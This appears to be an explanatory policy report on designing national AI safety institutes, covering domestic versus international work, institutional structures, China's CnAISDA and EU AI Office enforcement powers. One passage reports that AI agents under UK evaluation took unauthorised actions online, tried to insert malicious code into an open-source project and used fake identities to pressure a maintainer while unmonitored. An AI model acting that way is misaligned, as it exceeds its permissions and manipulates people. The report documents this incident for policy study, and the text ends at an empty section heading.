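# How to design a national AI safety institute: work at home or abroad, one organisation or a network

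## What AI safety institutes are and what their designers must decide

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises its government about them. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023. By late 2026, thirteen jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one, though not always under that name. The British institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the American one has been renamed twice, and the EU gives the job to its AI Office, which is also a regulator.

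### What an institute does

The core activity of an AI safety institute is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the UK institute asked in its early rounds whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether it could act on its own in ways that people would find hard to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards. Testing done before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing, and it gives the developer time to fix what the testers find.

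The simplest way to test a model is to run it through an automated set of tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model produce something harmful. Uplift studies measure how much further people get with a task when the model helps them, and agent tests give the model some autonomy and record what it does. Kore and Dhawan describe all of these methods in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, and add that the UK institute does not declare any model safe based on such tests. This caution is sensible. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, have pointed out that developers can train a model on the test questions. They also note that a small change to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

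Testing carries its own risks. Evaluators often lower a model's safeguards and give it tools and internet access, because ordinary conditions would hide some of its abilities. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how AI agents under evaluation at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute's staff found and disclosed the behaviour, and acknowledged that nobody had been actively monitoring the agent.

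Institutes do safety research partly because the science behind the tests is still new. The UK institute, for instance, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. It also published its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use and funds outside researchers through grants.

Institutes pass their findings to companies and other public bodies through guidance and standards. The US institute's draft guidance of July 2024 on the misuse of powerful models covered the main threats, ways to define risk thresholds and measures against theft of the model. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means making it a requirement or getting it adopted in practice. Most institutes stop at developing standards, and in 2024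 only the US and the EU had concrete plans to set them.

The remaining function is to exchange information with companies, academics, other agencies and other governments. Before Anthropic released its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the UK institute evaluated it and shared the results with the US institute. The UK institute also ran the work on the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which 30 jurisdictions commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

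### From a British taskforce to the Seoul statement

Britain provided the template for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that the companies at the summit committed to independent testing of their latest models. Such a commitment achieves little unless someone in government can do the testing, and few governments had people who could.

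The US announced its institute in the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a Statement of Intent to build up such bodies and link them. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The signatories wanted to develop best practices, share testing resources, exchange findings and monitor harms and incidents together.

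The signatories defined an institute's work broadly. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The "and/or" meant that a government could meet its commitment with a body that only wrote guidance, or only funded research, and it could choose almost any structure. The statement also set no deadline. Germany signed it in May 2024 and decided to create its institute in June 2026.

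### The first institutes as they looked in 2024

In the standard description of the early institutes, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute in October 2024. They identified the institutes in the UK, the US and Japan as a "first wave" with a common design. All three were government bodies with technical staff who did technical work, and they focused on the safety of advanced AI. Their functions were research, standards and cooperation, and evaluation was central to each.

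The paper gives equal weight to what these bodies were not: none had charge of AI policy as a whole, none had grown into a complex bureaucracy, and none could regulate. It argues that the lack of powers kept a small expert staff clear of procedure and political fights, and made companies more willing to let the staff in. Companies also had reason to cooperate because a government could always turn to legislation if they refused.

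The other four jurisdictions fitted the pattern less well. The EU AI Office enforces a law. Singapore had given the role to an existing research centre, Canada had announced little beyond a budget, and France was pursuing innovation alongside safety. Even the first-wave institutes were alike partly in what they intended to do, because only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan had said it would do no research and development of its own.

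Araujo and colleagues also reported three criticisms. The first was of the institutes' narrow focus, which some critics said neglected bias and fairness and others said would hurt innovation and competitiveness. The second was that institutes could duplicate the work of existing standards organisations and of each other. If every new institute ran the same general tests on the same few models, each would add less than the one before. The researchers suggested that newcomers specialise, and that countries with a place in the chip supply chain, such as Japan and the Netherlands, might take on the governance of computing power. The third criticism was that an institute that depends on companies for access may hesitate to criticise them. Much of this was prediction, because the oldest institute was then eleven months old.

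### What has changed since

The number of jurisdictions with AI safety institutes has nearly doubled, from seven in 2024 to thirteen. Wählisch lists eleven in September 2026, which are the earlier seven plus Australia, India, Kenya and South Korea. Germany and China are the other two.

The purpose of these institutes has also shifted. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, focused it on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. By October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for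 Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Germany's institute is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as the risks. Araujo and colleagues had guessed that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with innovation, and expected this to appeal to developing countries in particular. They did not foresee that a founder of the first wave would also combine the two.

Some institutes have also moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the UK government announced that responsibility for its institute would pass from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In Germany, the National Security Council decided to found the institute. The work has also become more operational. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says the UK institute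 is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents.

Legal power has changed least. The UK institute still cannot compel any company to share a model, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That may change, because in October 2026 the British government tabled a clause to a cyber security bill that would give the government itself broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

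### Two choices

A government setting up an AI safety institute has to decide whether the institute will mainly serve its own state or work with others. An inward-facing institute spends most of its effort on domestic tasks, such as testing models for ministers, writing guidance for domestic users or enforcing rules. An outward-facing institute spends most of its effort on cooperation, standards and representation abroad. Nearly every institute does some of both, and governments tend to announce both. For example, Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that Germany's new institute would assess risks and review laws for crises, and that the government also hoped to promote exchange with other states. Governments therefore have to decide how to divide an institute's effort between the two kinds of work, and which tasks to cut back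 first when staff are short.

The government also has to decide who will do the work. In a centralised structure, one organisation does it, with its own staff, budget and head. In a networked structure, several existing organisations share the work under a common name and coordinate in some way. India uses a variant called hub-and-spoke, in which a small central office coordinates and outside partners do most of the work. An institute that builds on an existing body can still be centralised. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank survey, distinguishes institutes built from scratch from those that grew out of older bodies. Singapore's is in the second group, but it is centralised because the country designated a single university centre.

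Neither decision determines the other. China and India both have networks, but China's works mainly abroad and India's mainly at home. The EU AI Office is a single organisation that mainly enforces a law at home. A single organisation that works mostly abroad is possible but harder to find. Japan's institute came nearest in 2024, when it planned to take up evaluations from other institutes through partnerships and to align Japanese guidelines with foreign ones. This combination may be rare because a government that mainly wants a voice abroad can get one without building a laboratory.

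The table places thirteen jurisdictions on both. The placements are judgements about where most of the work lies, and "both" means that neither side clearly dominates.

| Jurisdiction and body | Main direction | Structure | Host (at founding, unless dated) | Year | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Both, more inward since 2025 | Centralised | Cabinet Office (July 2026; earlier the science ministry) | 2023 | None |
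| US: CAISSI | Inward | Centralised | Commerce Department (November 2026) | 2023 | None |
| EU: AI Office | Inward | Centralised | European Commission | 2024 | Enforces the AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Both, leaning outward | Centralised | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Both | Centralised | Nanyang Technological University | 2022; institute since 2024 | None |
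| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Both | Centralised | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | None |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Both | Networked | Federal innovation ministry | 2024 | None |
| France: INESIA | Inward | Networked | Defence and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | 2025 | None |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Inward | Networked (hub-and-spoke) | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | 2025 | None |
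| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Outward | Networked | No single host | 2025 | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Inward | Centralised | Federal industry department | Announced 2025 | None |
| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Germany: DE-AISI | Inward | Networked | Federal cyber security office and Federal Network Agency (August 2026) | 2026 | None |

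Three entries need qualification. Kenya belongs to the international group of institutes, and Wählisch counts it among the countries that have one, but it is unclear whether a separate Kenyan body exists. The US centre remains part of the Commerce Department, although its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Germany's institute began as a "virtual" body that draws on two existing agencies, and the government has not yet chosen a permanent legal form for it.

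### Two kinds of network

The word "network" has two meanings here. It can mean several national organisations that together make up one country's institute. France's INESIA, for example, brings together a cyber security agency, a computer science institute, a testing laboratory and a group of experts on digital regulation. The word can also mean institutes from different countries that cooperate while each stays under its own government. The main network of this kind is the International Network, which ten members founded in November 2024 and whose full title has since changed.

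The difference matters because a national government can fund the members of a domestic network, assign them tasks, overrule them in a dispute or merge them if the arrangement fails. Nobody has these powers over the members of the International Network, so evidence about whether one kind of network works is weak evidence about the other.

A country's domestic structure does not determine whether it joins the International Network. The UK, which has a single organisation, and France, which has a domestic network, are both members. China also has a domestic network but is not a member. The "Chinese AI Safety Network" that Araujo and colleagues mention was an earlier grouping of research organisations with little government involvement, separate from the association founded in 2025. Germany's two agencies will soon have to divide the work between them while the institute they form joins its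 counterparts abroad.

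## Choosing between work at home and work abroad

Work abroad gives a government influence over rules it could not write alone. If institutes in several countries agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, developers will probably use that measure everywhere, even in countries that had no part in choosing it. An institute that takes part can argue for its country's languages and industries, and it can reuse tests that others have paid to develop. It can also open a channel to governments with which ordinary diplomats have few technical matters to discuss.

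Such a channel needs people with technical knowledge on both sides. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* (Asia Society, 2026) attributes the failure of the first official US–China talks on AI mainly to staffing. Both governments sent generalists to Geneva in May 2024, and the channel did not survive the change of US administration. The new president might have dropped it even if it had produced useful technical work, but it would then have had defenders.

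Work at home gives ministers advice from people who have tested the models themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and with bringing leading technical staff into government at lower salaries than companies pay. Work at home also helps regulators, who need someone to judge whether a company's own test results are credible. These benefits are easier to show to taxpayers than those of work abroad. A minister can point to a flaw that a company fixed, whereas a better clause in an international standard takes years to have an effect and is hard to credit to one institute.

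### Competition for staff, secrecy and trust

Work at home and work abroad draw on the same few specialists. An evaluator who spends a month on a drafting committee does not test models that month, and developers do not delay releases until the evaluator is free. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could set standards together. They would also need expertise in standardisation, which is a different skill from testing.

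Extra staff cannot solve the problem of secrecy, which can prevent an institute from sharing its work with foreign partners. Under a US executive order of June 2026, national security agencies and the US centre are developing a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Asia Society, it is classified because its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about US cyber operations. A test that only cleared US staff may see can help US officials but is of almost no use to a foreign partner. Also in June, administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluation reports.

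An institute can share its methods abroad more easily than its results. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear proliferation risks in a Top Secret setting. The agency and the company also developed classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. An institute that separates its methods from its findings early will have more to offer abroad.

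An institute also needs the trust of audiences that may want opposite things. The US centre assesses Chinese models for its own government, and the Asia Society thinks this makes it an awkward diplomatic partner for China, even though any serious talks would need its expertise. Conversely, an institute that takes care not to offend foreign partners may disappoint a security ministry that wants blunt assessments of those partners' models.

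Despite this competition, work at home often makes work abroad possible. For example, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that in 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models with Inspect, the framework the UK institute uses for its own tests. The UK gained that reach by releasing a good tool. Work abroad helps at home mostly by sparing a small institute from developing its own tests. But someone has to develop them, so a group of institutes that all specialised in diplomacy would soon have little to exchange.

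### China's association for work abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) exists mainly to represent China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is based on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

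The association grew out of pressures abroad and at home. Abroad, China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration in 2023 but was not among the ten founding members of the International Network a year later, though some Chinese experts attended the network's first meetings in San Francisco without formal membership. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, suggests that China was left out partly because it had no institute to send. At home, the Communist Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, and many observers expected a testing body to follow. Several groups competed for the role, founding institutes in Beijing and Shanghai and claiming on their websites to represent a Chinese institute. A coalition spared the government from choosing a winner and, in the view of Singer and colleagues,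 kept its regulatory options open.

CnAISDA's website appeared in early February 2025, in English only and with many dead links. The organisation launched publicly on 11 February at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and described it in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

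Eight organisations founded the association. Tsinghua supplies its address, its phone number and many of its best-known experts. The other members include Peking University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two state-backed research centres, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The remaining two have ties to the industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank that tests models and works on standards. The China Center for Information Industry Development had played little part in international AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suspect its job is either to provide support services or to speak for industrial development.

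CnAISDA's people matter more than its structure. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public voice. All three could speak to foreign experts and to the Chinese leadership before CnAISDA existed, and the association gave them a formal platform for doing so.

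In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, whereas the UK institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's founding document proposes a global framework centred on the United Nations, in which safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. It also calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Even the association's name changes with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. AI Frontiers concluded that China had created a platform for engagement rather than the supervision system the Communist Party had called for.

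For several months, only CnAISDA's own leaders said it had official backing. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning commission, confirmed this publicly in July 2025, at a session CnAISDA had organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported his confirmation in *Special Edition* (2025).

The association made its clearest contribution at home at the same session. In December 2024 an industry alliance had published safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, modelled closely on those that developers had made at the Seoul summit. CnAISDA provided the platform for a revised version, which gave more weight to misuse in high-risk settings and added a promise to take part in international dialogue. Concordia AI found five new signatories on the official website, besides the original 17, while AI Frontiers reported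 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was missing from the second round. These accounts may differ because the website carried over the earlier signatures. The commitments are voluntary, and the published accounts of how companies follow them were too general to show much.

Most domestic work takes place outside CnAISDA. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested 18 models for signs of dangerous capabilities, including help with biological attacks, strategic deception and self-replication. In March 2026 a group led by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, met for the first time. Its vice-chairs came from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou wanted to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.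 So CnAISDA works mainly abroad, but the Chinese state as a whole does both kinds of work through different bodies.

CnAISDA was still active in 2026. On 18 July it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from the UK, the US, Singapore and India. In *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the Institute for AI International Governance wrote that CnAISDA would represent China in exchanges with institutes around the world. The newsletter Geopolitechs had predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that a new international organisation proposed by China would take over this role. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization,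 on 16 July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe its programme as training and infrastructure for developing countries, which leaves room for CnAISDA's exchanges with other institutes.

CnAISDA's influence is limited. According to the Asia Society, US officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community as of June 2026. Political mistrust explains much of this, and the US has also placed trade restrictions on the Beijing Academy. But CnAISDA's design also makes engagement harder, because an agency that tests models has no obvious counterpart in a network that doesn't. The Asia Society hopes that official talks will push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority.

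China also still lacks the supervision system that its leaders asked for in 2024. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called in September for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Graylin and colleagues had found in July that regulators cared mostly about information control. In a sign that this may be changing, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control. Nothing suggests that CnAISDA will provide the supervision. It has given China a recognised place in discussions of AI safety at very low cost, but it has no test results of its own to contribute.

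### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore have sought influence through technical work that larger countries find useful. In 2024 Japan's institute and the US standards agency, NIST, published comparisons of Japan's AI guidelines for business with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Singapore had worked with NIST in 2023 on a similar comparison for its testing framework, AI Verify. A company that follows one set of rules can use such a comparison to see what more it must do to satisfy the other. The work also gives the smaller country a reason to meet regularly with the larger one.

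Their languages also gave both countries something distinctive to contribute to the International Network's joint tests. Developers train and test safeguards mostly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay or Japanese, and English-speaking testers will miss such failures. Testing in these languages also protects people at home, so it is one of the few tasks that serve both domestic and international aims without extra staff.

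Singapore has used its technical work to keep contacts on both sides of the US–China divide. Singer and colleagues report that it has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, and it also belongs to a network that China has not joined. Neither Singapore nor Japan has China's influence, and both depend on frameworks that others control. If NIST rewrites its framework, they have to redo their comparisons with it. But both bring finished work to meetings, which CnAISDA can do only by borrowing from its members.

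### Three ways to work with standards bodies

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they become binding when a law refers to them. The most established source of AI standards is a joint committee of two private international organisations, ISO and IEC. It had published 31 by August 2024 and was working on 35 more. Fort objected that the committee works slowly, typically revising a standard only every five years, and that readers must pay for most of the texts. Fort also noted that its members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI, so they rely on industry for advice and risk letting companies shape the rules. Fort wanted institutes involved because they have technical staff and no products to sell.

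Fort set out three models of cooperation and rated each on how fast it could react, how widely countries would accept its standards, and how much expertise it could draw on.

| Model | Participants | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | The ten countries and the EU that signed in Seoul in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, test methods |
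| US and China | Both countries, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive | The ISO/IEC committee, with 39 participating members in 2024 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, interoperability |

Like-minded countries could move fastest. Their institutes would agree on standards first and submit them to the ISO/IEC committee later. Fort hoped that other countries would copy the standards because of the institutes' reputation, but expected resistance from China and from the established standards bodies.

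The International Network brought this group together three months after the paper's research, and has worked more on science than on standards. Its present name includes "measurement, evaluation and science", which have to come before a standard. Fort's condition of wider mandates also remains unmet in an important case, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri still describe the UK institute as a security research body. Putting science first is defensible, because a safety threshold is of little use if two laboratories measure the same model and get different results.

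A standard shared by the US and China would be more about avoiding accidents than about common values. Fort suggested plans for responding to incidents, which both countries need and could agree on without revealing much about their models. When Fort's paper appeared, a Chinese institute was only a rumour. China has since created one, but it cannot run tests, and the US has moved its own centre towards national security and competitiveness. Fort envisaged the technical bodies moving first, but politicians have gone ahead of them. At their May 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, which may eventually give the institutes a task.

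The globally inclusive model requires the least new structure, because the committee already exists. Each country has one seat, which normally belongs to its national standards organisation, so an institute would advise that organisation or supply an expert for a working group. As of 2024, institutes had taken almost no part in this process. An institute can take this route without an agreement with other institutes, if its national standards organisation is willing to listen.

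China supports this route, at least officially. A plan issued at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 called for faster work on AI standards in ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunication agency. A year later, several people Graylin spoke to in Shanghai raised the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Graylin also reports a competing view of the World AI Cooperation Organization, that it is a place for China to set standards before the UN has produced anything binding. If an institute leaves standards for later, other countries may already have set them by the time it starts.

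### A British proposal to do both

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK institute build up a market at home and act as an honest broker abroad. They argue that it needs work it can do without privileged access, because that access depends on developers' goodwill. The White House exposed this dependence in September 2026 when it interrupted the institute's access to new models.

At home, that work would support AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for customers and the public. Assurance firms would use Inspect as a common tool, so new firms would not have to build their own. The institute would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want domestic suppliers. The UK's national accreditation body could then certify firms that meet them. Government purchases would create the first demand, and certification would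 help the firms win private customers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite figures of 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the present British sector, and a government estimate of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That estimate calls for caution, because it implies roughly twentyfold growth in a few years and comes from a government that wants to promote the sector. The case for common tools and clear requirements does not depend on such growth, because hospitals and power companies will want reliable checks even if the market stays small.

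Abroad, the institute would lead research on a few neglected problems, including how to check what an AI developer is doing without relying on its word (verification) and how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK can act as a broker between the US and China because it has the technical staff and is not an AI superpower itself. The UK institute's past contact with Chinese organisations gives the idea some support. But the UK is a close security ally of the US and depends on US companies for the models it tests, so Chinese officials may accept its research but still doubt that the UK is neutral.

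The plan's work at home and its work abroad can conflict. If the institute helps British firms win contracts, foreign partners may suspect that it favours test methods those firms already sell. It could reduce this suspicion by developing Inspect openly with other institutes, and by leaving certification and the choice of suppliers to other bodies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri leave certification to the accreditation body. They also warn against overloading the technical staff, and would not have the institute fund research or run AI projects across the public sector. The wider role at home goes beyond the institute's present remit, so it would need a political decision.

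### A decision procedure

A designer can settle most of the division with four questions, in this order.

1. **Does the country host frontier developers?** If it does, testing at home comes first, because the government is closest to the companies and will answer for their failures. If it does not, the institute should start from other countries' tests and look for what they leave out.
2. **Does the country have AI law to apply?** Legal deadlines do not wait for international meetings. The institute should set aside staff for the regulator before it promises anything abroad.
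3. **How large is the team?** With a hundred specialists an institute can test models and help write standards. With ten it needs a single speciality, preferably one that is useful both at home and to partners.
4. **Which allies share information with it?** If partners reliably share results, repeating their tests is a waste. If they do not, the first aim abroad should be an exchange of methods, which partners can agree to more easily than an exchange of secrets.

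The three cases below are invented, and the staff numbers are judgements meant to show the reasoning.

Suppose first that a developer state has several frontier companies, no AI law, a few close intelligence allies and an institute with 150 technical staff. About 110 of them might test models and do the research behind the tests, while 20 more turn the findings into advice for ministries. The other 20 would work abroad, mainly on shared methods and published tools. The institute should decide at the start which tests are secret, so that classified work does not take over the rest. If money runs short, it should cut conferences and general representation first and keep the work on methods, because the tests at home also depend on those methods. A developer state can also put its work abroad into a separate body, as China did, but then someone has to make sure that the testers and the representatives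 talk to each other.

A large market with an AI law but few frontier developers needs a different split of staff. If its institute had 60 technical staff, perhaps 40 would check companies' evidence and help the regulator, since foreign developers must satisfy the law to sell there. Another 15 would work on standards, which for such a state is almost entirely domestic work. The EU, for example, relies on European standards bodies to fill in the details of its AI Act, so vague or late standards make its own regulator's job harder. The last five would handle exchanges with other institutes, mainly to get early test results from the countries where the developers are based.

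The state that mainly adopts AI has the hardest choice because it has the fewest resources. With 12 people, no AI law and no partner that shares confidential results, it should leave general tests of frontier models to others. Eight people could test how the products used in its hospitals, banks and schools behave in local languages. Two could advise ministries on what to buy, and two could present the results abroad and bring back methods. A body devoted to representation might cost less, but the approach that seems to work for CnAISDA would be hard for a small adopter to copy. Foreign experts came to CnAISDA's events because China builds some of the world's most capable models. They have no such reason to visit a small adopter unless it has found something that their own tests missed.

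## Legal powers and access to models

Most institutes get access to the models they test because developers agree to it. A government can keep this voluntary arrangement, as the UK has. It can also let the institute test models and give a separate regulator the power to act on the results, or make one body responsible for both testing and enforcement, as the EU has done with its AI Office.

| Design | Nearest example | Can the testers demand a model? | Who can order a developer to fix it? |
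|---|---|---|---|
| Tester without powers | UK institute | No | Nobody |
| Tester with a separate regulator | The EU's scientific panel, in part | Only through the regulator | The regulator |
| Regulator that tests | EU AI Office | Yes | The European Commission, which the office belongs to |

### Testing by agreement

The British government set up its institute to inform rules and left others to make and enforce them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* promised evidence for policymakers and technical tools for regulation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Germany's institute also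 has no regulatory powers.

Under this design the company decides which model to hand over, when and in what form. The institute can ask for more time or for a version with weaker safeguards, but the company can refuse. After the tests, the institute reports its findings to the company, which decides what to change. The company often has good reason to fix a flaw, because doing so is cheaper before release than after an attack.

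An institute's access to models depends heavily on its agreement with the company. A useful agreement would settle how long before release the institute gets a model, whether it can test with the safeguards off, and who may publish what. It would also require the company to give notice and a reason before withholding a model, which would have been useful to the UK institute in September 2026.

### Testing for a separate regulator

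An institute can also run the tests while a regulator with legal powers decides what to do about the results. Many countries divide aviation safety this way. Investigators establish why an aircraft crashed, and another authority decides what airlines and manufacturers must change.

The nearest thing in AI is the EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the office a "qualified alert" about a model, with the facts and its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer. The panel is only a partial example, because it is not a laboratory. Most members work in academia and serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the European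 Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

This design is weakest at the point where findings pass to a regulator. A qualified alert permits the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. Elsewhere, the regulator may not be able to act at all. If the UK institute passed its findings to the regulators Baroness Lloyd had in mind, many could do little with them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* observes that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise in AI. A health regulator might stop hospitals from using a product built on a flawed model, but it could hardly make a foreign developer repair the model.

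### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The rules require every developer to document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these risks as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

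Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four powers to enforce these duties. One is to demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Another, under Article 92, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

The Commission's third power, under Article 93, is to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

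Fines are the fourth power. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it can fine on any of four grounds:

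- breaking the Act's rules
- failing to answer a demand for information, or answering it wrongly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission requested
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

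The detailed rules on access probably give testers more access than most voluntary agreements will. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing. A company that can watch an evaluation could learn which questions to prepare for next time.

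The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one, looking back at least 12 months. These checks protect the experts' independence but may leave fewer to choose from, because experienced testing firms often work for developers.

The regulation also lets companies defend themselves. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the company has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents the findings rely on. Because these steps take time, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points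 to a breach.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should learn of these models early. But the Act does not require developers to routinely submit new models for government testing before release.

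### How the Commission has used its powers

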